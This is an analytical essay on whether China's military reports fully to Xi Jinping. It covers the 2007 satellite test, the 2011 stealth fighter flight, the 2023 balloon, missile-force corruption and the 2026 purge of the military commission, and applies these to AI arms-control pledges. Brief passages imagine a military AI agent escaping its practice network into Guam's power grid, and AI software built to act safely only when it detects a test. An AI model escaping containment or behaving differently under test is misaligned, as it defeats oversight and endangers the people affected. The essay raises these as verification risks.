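
Xi could see what the PLA was building in the Spratlys from published photographs, and a tenant could report an army hotel that stayed open. But for most of what the PLA does, he depends on reports from subordinates. People who doubt that those reports reach the top usually cite the destruction of a satellite in January 2007, the first flight of a stealth fighter in January 2011, and a balloon over the United States in early 2023. Each time, the PLA alarmed foreigners by doing something that Chinese officials seemed not to have known about.

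If the PLA doesn't tell the foreign ministry what it is doing, foreigners can't rely on what Chinese diplomats say about it, but the PLA may still be doing exactly what its chairman wants. The chairman has less control than he appears to if the PLA doesn't inform the chairman himself. Hu Jintao was chairman in 2007 and 2011, before the 2015–16 reform, so only the balloon incident tests the arrangements Xi has made.

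### The satellite, January 2007

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese ballistic missile carried an interceptor into space, where it hit Fengyun-1C, an old Chinese weather satellite. It was China's first success in four attempts over two years, according to The Washington Times (2007). The US government asked Beijing about the test soon afterwards and got no real answer, according to *Rogue Warriors?*, Mulvenon's essay from that winter. The White House made the test public on 18 January. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he had only seen the foreign reports, and a defence ministry official called them hearsay. Chinese diplomats admitted the test to a visiting American official that weekend, and the foreign ministry confirmed it publicly on 23 January, twelve days after the test.

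The idea that Hu might not have known came from Washington. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, asked in the *New York Times* "at what level in the Chinese government are people witting", but offered no intelligence to answer the question. He also said that the American protests would get the matter discussed at the highest levels in China, so he had a reason to raise Hu's name in public.

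The evidence that the foreign ministry didn't know about the anti-satellite test is fairly good. Within weeks, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2007) concluded that the PLA had told the ministry nothing. Chinese scholars told American diplomats the same thing, according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing cable *Chinese Scholars Comment on Anti-Satellite Test* (2007), later published by WikiLeaks. One insisted that the ministry "was not lying" when it seemed unaware. None of the scholars had known of the test beforehand, so they were reasoning from how the system usually works. But American scholars who conducted interviews in Beijing found a precedent. They came away fairly sure that the PLA's navy had not told the ministry before it sent a nuclear submarine through Japanese waters in November 2004, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test*.

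The ministry may have claimed to have seen only the foreign reports because it was under orders to say nothing. But in that case, it would probably have had a better answer ready for when the orders changed. Mulvenon points out that in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, China published a prepared statement calling for a world summit on nuclear disarmament. In 2007, it offered only two sentences about the peaceful use of space.

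Mulvenon considers three possibilities about what Hu knew. Hu may have known nothing of the programme, known of the programme but not the date of this test, or known everything and misjudged how foreigners would react. Mulvenon thinks the second is most likely, although he admits that the first best explains the silence. A leader who has just discovered a secret weapons programme needs time to investigate, while one who approved it years ago only has to ask for the details.

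The second still seems right. The programme had already made three attempts, which would have been hard to hide from the chairman for two years. China's defence white papers from 1998 to 2004 had all opposed weapons in space, but the one published in December 2006, a few weeks before the test, left that language out, so someone with influence over the document evidently knew the test was coming. The scholars who spoke to the embassy were certain that Hu knew, and one saw "absolutely no way" to hold the test without his approval. A commentator quoted in The Space Review guessed that the date had appeared "somewhere on page 47 of the agenda" of a Politburo Standing Committee meeting, since nobody abroad had complained about the earlier attempts.

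Hu could also have known about the test without recognising its consequences for other countries. Two American specialists, Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, talked to Chinese people close to the programme and presented what they heard at an event that November (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens 2007, *A Different View of China's ASAT Test*). They said that engineers had driven the project and tested the weapon when the technology was ready. The collision added a lot of debris to an orbit that other countries use, but the leaders had probably heard only that the risk to any other satellite would rise by about 1 per cent, which an engineer would consider small. One of the embassy's scholars had independently suggested that the PLA might have described the test in such technical terms that its international consequences didn't stand out.

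Kulacki and Lewis's informants had an obvious interest in presenting a space weapon as a bureaucratic mistake, but their account is plausible. This kind of failure is harder to fix than secrecy. For example, a PLA report on a drone's software could accurately state an error rate of 1 per cent and still leave the chairman unaware that most of the errors involved fishing boats.

### The stealth fighter, January 2011

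Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, went to Beijing in January 2011 to repair relations between the two militaries. On 11 January, a few hours before he met President Hu Jintao, the PLA flew its J-20 stealth fighter for the first time, at Chengdu. Hu and his civilian advisers looked startled when Gates mentioned the flight, according to a *New York Times* account in NDTV's *Test of stealth fighter clouds US-China meet*. A senior American official told reporters it was clear that "none of the civilians in the room had been informed", Garamone reported in *Gates*, for the American military's press service. Hu then confirmed the flight and said it was a planned test unrelated to the visit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011).

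The only evidence that Hu didn't know about the flight is therefore how some Americans read his and his advisers' faces during a meeting. Hu confirmed the flight and gave a reason for its timing before the meeting ended, so either somebody told him on the spot or he already knew something. The impression that he didn't know also suited Gates, who had come to propose a dialogue that would include both Chinese civilians and officers. The same official cited the episode as proof that such a dialogue was needed. Chinese state media insisted that the timing was a coincidence but did not respond to the claim that the PLA had failed to inform Hu, according to The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011).

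Three days later in Tokyo, Gates said the flight showed a "disconnect" between China's military and civilian leaders. He grouped it with the satellite test and a 2009 confrontation with an American surveillance ship. But he said he had no doubt that Hu and the civilian leadership had ultimate authority over the PLA (Los Angeles Times, *Gates confident of China leader's control over military*, 2011).

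Some observers thought Hu was pretending to be surprised. He was due in Washington for a state visit eight days later, so he had a reason to pretend if he wanted to show off a new fighter without spoiling the trip. Federal News Network's *Chinese make stealthy move* (2011) reported the theory that the flight was an orchestrated show of power with plausible deniability. RANE's *A Chinese Flight Test and U.S. Demands* (2011) also found it hard to believe that Hu hadn't known. But a chairman looks foolish if he appears not to know what his own air force did that morning, and Hu could have denied any connection with the visit without appearing ignorant of the flight.

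*China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) gives a more mundane explanation that accounts for more of the facts. Photographs and reports on Chinese military websites suggested that the PLA had planned to fly the J-20 on 10 January but cancelled because of cloud. Xi Jinping, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, was reportedly in Chengdu that day and sat in the cockpit. If so, Hu must have known that the J-20 was ready to fly, but nobody could have told him in advance exactly when it would fly, because that depended on the weather.

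By the time Hu met the American defence secretary, hours after the flight, pictures of the J-20 in the air were already on Chinese websites, so the PLA was hardly hiding it. If Hu really was surprised, his staff had failed to tell him something that was already public. That would be bad staff work at the top rather than disobedience by the air force.

### The balloon, February 2023

The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023 and within four days was over Malmstrom Air Force Base, a nuclear missile base in Montana, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials*. The Pentagon disclosed it on 2 February. On 3 February China's foreign ministry issued a conciliatory statement calling it a civilian weather balloon, and on 4 February the United States shot it down off South Carolina. The US government then said that the debris did not match China's explanation and that the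 balloon belonged to a PLA-directed surveillance fleet that had flown over more than forty countries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. says China balloon could collect intelligence signals*, 2023).

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 17 February that Xi probably knew about the balloon programme but not about this flight until it was in the news. He added, "I suspect he asked his military about it, and his military started to backpedal" (Schmitt and Montague 2023, *Balloon Crisis Highlighted a Split in China's Leadership, Pentagon Official Says*). Joe Biden repeated the idea in June, when he called Xi a dictator and said the balloon had embarrassed him (Washington Free Beacon, *White House Shuts Down Pentagon Request To Display Chinese Spy Balloon*). Both men saw secret intelligence that may have supported them, but Kahl said "suspect", and neither cited any evidence. The claim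 also helped the administration, which wanted to resume talks with Xi and could do so more easily if he hadn't sent the balloon.

Even if Kahl was right, it isn't surprising that Xi had not heard about the flight beforehand. The chairman has to approve troop operations, but the PLA probably treats a flight by one balloon in a large fleet as routine intelligence collection that doesn't need his approval, just as an American president doesn't choose the route of every spy plane.

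The days after 28 January are more worrying. American officials told NBC News that China could control the balloon in flight, so somebody in the PLA presumably knew it was heading for Montana days before the US secretary of state was due in Beijing. If Xi learned of the balloon from the Pentagon's announcement, the PLA had failed for most of a week to warn him of a crisis it could see coming. That would be the only direct evidence in these three incidents of a gap between the PLA and Xi himself. It depends on Kahl's suspicion being right and on the balloon having worked properly. The officials quoted in the Free Beacon's account would not say whether it had malfunctioned, and its operators may have lost track of it.

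Once the story broke, Beijing responded much faster than it had in 2007. The foreign ministry answered the day after the disclosure, and Xi personally approved the statement, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in National Review's *Xi Signed Off on China's First Surveillance-Balloon Statement*. The reform may partly explain the faster response, although the foreign ministry could also have learned from the embarrassment of 2007.

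If the Americans were right about the debris, the statement was false. Either the PLA told Xi that it was a weather balloon and he believed it, or he knew it wasn't and approved a cover story. Kahl's account makes the cover story more likely, because if Xi knew that the PLA flew spy balloons, he would surely have wondered about this one. On that reading, Xi lacked information for a few days at most, and the statement misled foreigners and perhaps the diplomats who had to defend it.

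### Why everything meets at the chairman

Specialists call an organisation a stovepipe when it passes information up its own chain of command but not across to other organisations. Every large government has some stovepipes, but China is an extreme case because the PLA's chain and the civilian one meet almost nowhere below the top.

Swaine's *China's Assertive Behavior*, a series of essays from the end of the Hu period, describes what this meant for events like the first two. The chairman probably knew about major weapons programmes but was "almost certainly not told beforehand" of individual tests, small patrols or the rules for intercepting foreign aircraft. No regulation required the PLA to clear these with civilian officials, whereas in Washington the National Security Council staff would make sure that happened. Inside the PLA, the departments that ran operations and training outranked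 the foreign affairs office and didn't consult it, and no officer was responsible for considering how a test would look abroad. Swaine based much of this on interviews and warns that almost none of it can be verified, but it closely fits the events of 2007 and 2011.

Scobell (2017) concludes in *Civil-Military "Rules of the Game"* that civilians control the PLA only through the chairmanship of the CMC. Scobell describes how, after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao wanted to put the government's relief headquarters and the PLA's in the same place. Even in that emergency, General Guo Boxiong, a vice-chairman of the CMC, reportedly refused because the premier was not in his chain of command.

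This makes the chairman a bottleneck. He has to run the Party, the government and the economy as well as the military, and he can only ask about problems he has heard of. His staff can't do much of the asking for him because, by Scobell's account, few of those who help him with the CMC's work are civilians, and the rest are PLA officers. *PLA Influence on China's National Security Policymaking*, a book edited by Phillip Saunders and Andrew Scobell, describes the PLA as having a monopoly on expertise and information in national security. The dependence gets worse in a crisis. Swaine (2012) found that senior leaders then often rely on the military for intelligence, so the PLA may be reporting on trouble it caused.

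Xi differs from Hu in ways that should help. In a chapter of the same book, Nan Li distinguishes between leaders who court the PLA and leaders who force it to do things it would rather not do. He puts Hu in the first group and predicted that Xi would move into the second (*PLA Influence on China's National Security Policymaking*). Xi soon did so by reorganising the PLA, and in the process abolished the department that had almost certainly carried out the satellite test. Officers are also more likely to volunteer information to a chairman they fear, though this may not hold for bad news.

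But Xi mostly shortened the vertical chains and did little to connect them. In 2013 he created a National Security Commission, which he also chairs, partly to do the coordinating that Swaine found missing. The chairman responsibility system is the best evidence for the direct line that optimists describe, but it is also part of the sceptics' case, because the more decisions it reserves for Xi, the more questions have to wait until he has time. When he knows that something is urgent he can settle it in a day, as he did with the balloon statement. But an AI pledge would depend on matters he is unlikely to hear about unless he asks, such as whether a brigade has switched off the step at which a person approves a strike.

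### A warning from Washington about AI

The AI incident channel that the U.S. and China agreed on in September 2026 is meant for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The governments don't seem to have said who will answer on the Chinese side. Since civilians negotiated the channel, we can suppose that a civilian ministry will.

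Now suppose that the PLA's Cyberspace Force is training an AI agent to break into electricity networks. During an exercise, the agent gets out of its practice network and into the computers of a power company on Guam, an American island with large military bases. Engineers there find it on a Saturday night, and Washington asks through the channel whether the software is Chinese and whether China can stop it. Before Beijing could give a true answer, something like this would have to happen:

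1. The duty officer at the ministry tells his minister, because he can't question the Cyberspace Force himself.
2. The minister tells the General Office of the Party's Central Committee, which, according to Swaine's informants, handles routine contact between civilian leaders and the Party bodies in the military.
3. Someone there decides whether to wake Xi, and passes the question to the CMC's General Office.
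4. The CMC's General Office asks the Cyberspace Force.
5. The Cyberspace Force works out which of its units might be responsible and asks them.
6. The unit asks the engineers who built the agent, who may work for a company.

The answer then has to come back the same way, and Xi or someone he trusts has to decide how much of it to tell the Americans. The ministry would also have to ask the Ministry of State Security and the big technology firms, since the agent could be theirs. Twelve handovers at an hour each would take half a day, and by then a self-copying program could be in many power companies.

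The fifth and sixth steps are likely to be the slowest. The officers who fired at the satellite in 2007 knew they had hit it, but a unit whose agent has escaped may not know, because the copy in its own laboratory is still there and looks normal. Its commander might prefer to be sure before he reports anything, even if he does not intend to report falsely.

Meanwhile, the duty officer has to answer Washington. If he says he has no information, he will be telling the truth, as the foreign ministry's spokesman probably was in January 2007. The Americans took that answer as evasion or as a sign that Hu had lost control of the PLA, even though only a dead satellite was at stake. With power failing on Guam, an American commander might well take the same answer as cover for an attack.

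A call between the two militaries, under the memorandum they are negotiating, would skip the first three steps. But the PLA officers who deal with foreigners can't give orders to the Cyberspace Force either, and the Americans might not know at first that the PLA was involved.

Beijing would find it even harder to warn Washington first. In 2007, 2011 and 2023, the Americans saw what had happened and raised it themselves. If the agent on Guam did nothing visible for a month, a warning could only begin with the unit that lost it. The commander would have to report his own mistake before anyone asked, and each superior would have to pass the report on.

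Xi could shorten the route with one order. He could put a PLA officer at the Chinese end of the channel and authorise that officer to question any unit directly. The officer could also be allowed to send a first reply, saying that China is checking and that no one ordered an attack, once the CMC's operations centre had confirmed it, without waiting for the chairman. This would give a colonel some of the authority that Xi has spent a decade centralising. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Test calls would be an easy way to start. If Washington asked about an invented incident without notice, on a Saturday night, both governments would learn how long Beijing takes to find out what the PLA is doing.

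## Missile force corruption and the hiding of failures

Xi lacked the facts about the balloon for less than a week, if the Pentagon's Colin Kahl was right. In the Rocket Force, officers and the people who bought its weapons seem to have hidden much more serious problems from him for years. Xi began removing them in 2023, and in May 2026 a military court gave two former defence ministers suspended death sentences. The Rocket Force holds most of China's nuclear missiles, so it should be the part of the PLA that Xi watches most closely.

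### The fall of the missile generals

In late July 2023 the CMC's Equipment Development Department, which buys the PLA's weapons, asked the public to report procurement violations dating back to 2017. The notice listed eight kinds of violation, including leaks of secrets and "lack of supervision", according to The Standard's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe*. DW gives the starting date as October 2017, shortly after Li Shangfu took over the department. The request therefore covered nearly all the time that Li, by then defence minister, had run it.

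On 31 July Xi replaced both the Rocket Force's commander, Li Yuchao, and its political commissar with an admiral and an air force general. Erickson (2025), in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*, calls this unprecedented. He counts at least eight generals with Rocket Force careers who fell between that month and August 2024, including three current or former commanders, two deputy commanders and the head of the force's equipment department. Xi presumably wanted outsiders who owed nothing to anyone in the missile force, but the new commander, Wang Houbin, fell too. General He Weidong, a CMC vice-chairman, presided over Wang's promotion ceremony, and Li Shangfu and Miao Hua, the PLA's top political officer, attended. Xi has since removed all three.

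Li Shangfu disappeared from public view at the end of August 2023. He lost his post as defense minister that October, and the Party expelled him the following June. His predecessor, Wei Fenghe, had once commanded the Rocket Force. On 7 May 2026 a military court convicted Wei of taking bribes and Li of both taking and offering them, according to Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026). Both received death sentences that will be commuted after two years to life imprisonment, with no parole or further reduction. JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026) describes these as the heaviest penalties for senior officers since Xi's anti-corruption campaign began.

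*Corruption and PLA Generals* (Gunnell 2026) estimates from 63 cases that about 85 per cent of officers who face an official corruption inquiry never receive a public verdict. The published accounts of the two ministers' verdicts mention bribes but not missiles, silos or false reports. It is reasonable to suppose that the bribes were connected to bad equipment, since Li ran procurement and Wei ran the missile force, but the court did not say so.

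The investigation of the Rocket Force has continued. In September 2025 the force disqualified 74 expert bid evaluators and 116 suppliers for offences including collusion, according to The Star's *China's military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption in air force* (2025). In August 2026 the military opened a phone line, to run until the end of November, for reports of procurement violations in the force, according to Reuters' *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026).

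### Water, fuel and silo lids

On 6 January 2024, eight days after China's legislature expelled nine generals, Bloomberg reported that US intelligence believed some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and the lids of some silos did not work properly. The Arms Control Association's *Chinese Military Purge Said to Show Corruption, Weakness* notes that Bloomberg did not identify its source. The flaws had reportedly shaken Xi's confidence that the PLA could manage a major operation such as an invasion of Taiwan, according to TWZ's *Water-Filled Missiles, Silo Problems Behind China Purge*.

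The Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers had discovered some of the silo fields in satellite images, wrote to the US defence secretary three days later. In the letter (*What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles*, 2024), it asked whether such intelligence existed and, if so, why the Pentagon had left it out of the previous October's report on the Chinese military. It noted that the Pentagon's Cold War reports had greatly overstated Soviet strength.

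The claim about water is more doubtful. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos in its three new fields with solid-fuel DF-31-class missiles. A factory casts solid fuel into the body of the rocket, so nobody can drain it and pour in water. The story could still be true of China's older liquid-fuelled missiles. Chinese speakers also talk of "injecting water" into padded goods or statistics, and an American analyst may have taken the phrase literally.

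The claim about the lids is better supported than the claim about water, which the Pentagon does not seem to have repeated. The Pentagon's 2024 report suggested that the dismissals might be connected to fraud in building silos, and its 2025 report mentions "malfunctioning lids installed on missile silos" as a result of corrupt procurement. The 2025 report adds that the sinking of a new submarine beside its pier was "possibly" another result.

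The Pentagon expects some disruption to readiness in the short term and perhaps a better force later. In 2024 it thought the investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos. CSIS's *China's Waterlogged Missiles Don't Matter* also warned against assuming that any flaws would last, given how strongly Xi had reacted. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired a DF-31B about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, and that December it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. Those missiles had fuel, but the December launches came from a training centre, so they don't show whether the silo lids in the three fields can now open.

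Even if engineers have fixed every lid, somebody in the PLA accepted faulty ones. A contractor delivered them, an officer presumably signed for them, and a brigade then took over the silos. At each stage somebody could have reported the fault but apparently either missed it or chose not to report it.

### When hiding a failure pays

In his 2003 book *Armed Servants*, the American political scientist Peter Feaver modeled such decisions as a principal-agent problem. Civilian leaders decide how closely to monitor the military, which takes time and effort. Officers decide whether to do a job as the civilians want, which Feaver calls working, or as they prefer, which he calls shirking. By this definition, an officer who stays up all night making a broken system look ready is shirking. Officers are more likely to shirk if their wishes differ widely from the civilians', if they are unlikely to be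 caught, and if they expect mild punishment. Feaver wrote about American generals, but the reasoning applies wherever a superior can't see everything.

Suppose a brigade commander has to certify that his new drones identify targets correctly 95 per cent of the time, but his own trials show 80 per cent. The numbers below are invented, with damage to his career measured in arbitrary points. If he admits the shortfall, he is certain to lose a promotion, which is 20 points of damage. If he signs anyway, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out, which would mean 100 points of damage. The expected damage from signing is 0.10 × 100 = 10 points, less than the 20 from admitting the shortfall, so he signs.

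If Xi triples the penalty to 300 points, the commander can expect to lose 30 points by hiding the failure and still only 20 by admitting it, so he tells the truth. The harsher penalty also deters fraud. An officer offered a bribe worth 25 points to accept bad drones, with the same chance of getting caught, would take it under the old penalty but refuse it under the new one.

That calculation assumes that an honest report is safe. In practice, it may bring investigators, who could decide that the commander caused the problem or discover that he once paid for a promotion. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance of this, and the penalty is the same as for hiding the shortfall. The expected loss from admitting it is then 20 + 0.15 × 100 = 35 points under the old penalty and 20 + 0.15 × 300 = 65 under the new one.

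| Penalty | Chance that an honest report gets him punished | Cost of admitting | Cost of hiding | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 20 | 10 | Hides |
| 300 | 0% | 20 | 30 | Admits |
| 100 | 15% | 35 | 10 | Hides |
| 300 | 15% | 65 | 30 | Hides |

When an officer can be punished for an honest report, tripling the penalty increases the advantage of hiding a problem from 25 points to 35. An officer hides the problem whenever *dP* is less than *C* + *bP*, where *d* is the chance of discovery, *b* is the chance that an honest report gets him punished, *P* is the penalty and *C* is the fixed loss from admitting the problem. If *b* is at least as large as *d*, no penalty is high enough to make him honest. The same penalty still discourages taking bribes, because an officer who refuses a bribe has nothing to report.

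Nobody outside the PLA can measure *b* or *d*, but there is some reason to think *b* is not small. Gunnell expects bribery in the PLA to occur mostly in promotions and in the purchase and development of weapons. An officer who bought his post has good reason to keep investigators away from his unit, even when the problem is a technical fault he didn't cause. The model also leaves out decent motives. Some officers will report a faulty drone because they don't want it to kill their own men.

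Xi could make honesty the better choice by raising *d*, with more and better inspections, or by lowering *b*. American airline pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the regulator usually does not penalise them for unintentional ones. The PLA's telephone lines, by contrast, are meant to find people to punish.

### Complaints inside the PLA

According to the Pentagon, He Weidong told military delegates to the legislature in March 2024 that the PLA was receiving poor equipment and that people were making false reports to the CMC's leaders. He also called for a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities". Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post found the remark brief and ambiguous. They thought it could refer to flawed weapons and to deception in training, such as exercises staged to make a unit look good.

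Staged exercises would worsen another problem the PLA sees in its officers, which it calls the "five incapables". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), explains that the term refers to officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy their forces and deal with surprises. A commander who knows beforehand when the mock enemy will come and by which road needs hardly any of these abilities, and his superiors won't find out if he lacks them.

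Xi knows that some of the reports he receives are false, and he has had generals say so in public. But that doesn't mean he knows which ones, and he can't have them all checked.

Some of the people who do the checking have been corrupt themselves, including many of the 74 disqualified bid evaluators. Zhang Jianhua, who ran a military project review centre at the defence industry's civilian regulator, took more than 55 million yuan (about 8 million dollars) between 2008 and 2025. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in August 2026, according to Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). The court said he had helped people with official approvals and investments, but did not say he had passed faulty weapons. In 2025 a deputy secretary of the CMC's discipline commission lost his seat on a national advisory body, often a sign that an officer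 is under investigation. In the model, a corrupt inspector lowers the chance of discovery, however many inspections are officially carried out.

According to Gunnell, the Equipment Development Department issued a code of ethics in December 2025 that requires equipment evaluators to be "objectively impartial". To show why they might not be, he gives the example of a manufacturer whose product is behind schedule and needs approval from a senior officer in the department.

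### What a unit could misreport about AI

There seems to be no public case of a PLA unit faking an AI system's performance, but PLA researchers describe conditions that would make such faking easy. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred articles published in 16 journals and the Chinese press between January 2024 and July 2025. In these articles, PLA researchers complain that they lack real data, particularly from complex air combat and from under water, where sensors work badly. They propose to fill the gap with simulated data and methods that learn from small samples.

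A unit could therefore report a test result that is accurate but misleading. If engineers train a targeting program on simulated ships and test it on more simulated ships, it may score 97 per cent. The commander can honestly report that score, although nobody knows how well the program would perform on real ships in fog.

A unit can also report honestly and still be wrong because it ran too few tests. If a drone attacks the right target in all of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 14 per cent, since a drone that bad would pass such a test about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the drone fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the unit would need about 300 trials without a failure. Few brigades will run that many trials in realistic conditions before telling Beijing that a new drone works.

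Staged exercises would make both problems worse. Wang and colleagues think the PLA's best source of real data is using its AI systems in exercises or combat, and since it isn't fighting a war, that leaves exercises. If the mock enemy always follows a script, a program trained on data from the exercise will learn that script. People who later test the program on data from a similar exercise will get an excellent result, even if no one has lied to them.

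A unit could also exaggerate how much AI it uses. Xi has told the PLA to speed up its use of AI, so a commander gains by claiming progress. Wang and colleagues found many reports of units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and many others on training. They found only concepts, and no publicised results, for AI that speeds up combat decisions or coordinates groups of drones. This may be because the PLA keeps such projects secret. The researchers could read only the abstracts of many articles. Their sources end in July 2025, and the PLA may well have fielded more AI since.

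For a pledge like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, the most important report is on whether a person really reviews the targets. A log of approvals can't show this if the operator approves every target. He may also approve bad targets in good faith because he doesn't understand the system. PLA writers worry about this. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that an AI model can't take responsibility, so its users must know its limits and it must be clear who is accountable. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which officers stop looking at anything the software hasn't shown them.

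An inspector could test the operators by slipping false targets, such as a hospital or one of the PLA's own trucks, into the list that the software shows them. Airports test their X-ray screeners in much the same way. If an operator approves nearly all the false targets, he isn't reviewing them. But a unit that expects the test will be careful only that day.

### Inspecting a silo and inspecting software

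An inspector can check a silo lid without special training by ordering the crew to open it and timing how long it takes. The result will probably stay valid for a while. Foreigners also have some chance of checking, because a satellite overhead at the right moment could photograph the open silo. The PLA still ended up with bad lids, so whoever accepted them was corrupt or careless, or never asked the crew to open one.

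Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US commission that AI for battlefield support is harder to observe than hardware, and that corruption could damage the PLA's AI work as it reportedly damaged its missiles. An inspector with access to a base could compare the program on a drone with the approved version by computing a short digital fingerprint of each. A match would show that nobody has altered the file, but not whether the approved version works well or whether the unit will load another one after the inspector leaves.

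He also can't learn how an AI system behaves by reading it, as he might with a simple program. The behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that the system adjusted during training, and even its designers can't predict from those numbers how it will handle an unfamiliar image. He has to test it, and his tests cover only the situations he thought of.

Software can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with a program that reduced emissions only when it detected an emissions test. Regulators took years to catch it, even though they had good laboratories and could buy the cars from any dealer. A PLA unit or its contractor could do something similar with much less effort, by programming a drone to wait for a person's approval only when it is over a known training range.

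The inspector's best chance is still a surprise test in a place the unit didn't expect. Engineers with no stake in the result would have to run it, but Stokes lists a shortage of people who can operate AI among the obstacles to the PLA's plans.

### How long it took Xi to find out

The optimists can fairly reply that the Rocket Force cases show Xi does find out about wrongdoing. He discovered it in one of the most secret parts of the PLA, among officers who had risen under him, and he publicly punished two former ministers when he could have let them retire. Officers who saw dozens of colleagues disappear after 2023 probably now think that wrongdoing is more likely to be discovered.

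But the discovery took a long time. The Equipment Development Department's call of July 2023 covered offences going back to October 2017, almost six years earlier. The courts took nearly three more years to reach a verdict on the ministers. Zhang Jianhua took bribes for 17 years, including some after he had retired. The shortest arguable delay is about two years, from 2021, when outside researchers found the silo fields, to the dismissals of mid-2023, assuming the lids were installed around the time the fields were found. Xi may also have known before he acted. Even two years is long for AI, because a unit might replace its software several times in that time, and its commander might have moved to another post before anybody checked the version he certified.

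It is also unclear how Xi found out. He may have learned from an audit, a tip from a rival, or the confession of someone arrested for something else. An audit he ordered would be stronger evidence that his system of control works than a lucky confession would.

Investigators found bribery, at least according to the published verdicts, which leaves evidence that discipline inspectors know how to look for, such as bank accounts, apartments and suddenly rich relatives. A commander who reports 95 per cent when his trials showed 80, and takes no money for it, leaves no such evidence. If he gets his promotion and there is no war, probably nobody will ever have a reason to check his test records.

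## The removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in 2026

On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law, extending the round of removals that Xi began in 2023. Zhang was the PLA's top general and the senior vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu was the chief of the CMC's Joint Staff Department. Zhang had been a close ally of Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Liu had taken the call from Washington in December 2023, when the US and Chinese militaries began talking again.

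Five officers sat on the Central Military Commission with Xi when he made the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Four of them have since been removed in disgrace, so most of the top officers who would have received any order Xi gave the PLA after Lima are no longer in their posts.

### How the commission emptied

Xi chose six officers for the commission in 2022, and five have since fallen. Li Shangfu was the first, in October 2023, followed by Miao Hua in November 2024, the vice-chairman He Weidong in October 2025, and then Zhang and Liu, according to the Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). At its October 2025 meeting, the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions of He, Miao and seven other officers. One of the seven was Lin Xiangyang, whose Eastern Theatre Command is responsible for missions around Taiwan, according to *Military Purges at China's Fourth Plenum Have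 Implications for Readiness* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA. Caixin's *China Promotes Military Graft Buster to Top Leadership Post* (2025) reported that the same meeting made Zhang Shengmin, the military's chief corruption investigator, a vice-chairman.

The formal steps against Zhang Youxia took nine months. State media reported his removal from the CMC on 28 August 2026, according to *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. On 21 September, the Party leadership expelled him and Liu Zhenli from the Party and passed their cases to military prosecutors. At the end of October, the Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, including Zhang's.

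Xi has purged members of the Central Military Commission before, on a smaller scale. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts four current or former members purged in his first five years and six more since about 2023.

### Who is left in December 2026

The CMC now consists of Xi and Zhang Shengmin. The Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo at its October 2026 meeting but added nobody to the CMC, and no meeting that could have added members seems to have taken place since. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) points out that Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

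Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the Central Military Commission, used to run the inspectorate, which was supposed to check on the commanders. In July 2026 Xi gave that job to Zhang Shuguang, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping appoints new military anti-corruption chief* (2026). The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* describes how the two men worked in the same inspection system for years.

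It is harder to tell who runs the departments. The table draws on Lim's account from August and an undated list of officers by CCAS, an Indian research centre, so some names may be out of date.

| CMC department | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| Joint Staff | No chief since Liu's fall; Lt. Gen. Zhu Chuansheng is one of the deputies |
| Political Work | No director since Miao's fall; a deputy is in charge |
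| Logistics | Lt. Gen. Chen Chi |
| Equipment Development | Unclear |
| Training | Lt. Gen. Liu Di |
| Mobilisation | Lt. Gen. Zhang Like |

Lim writes that the chief of joint staff's post had not been vacant since the Cultural Revolution. He also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

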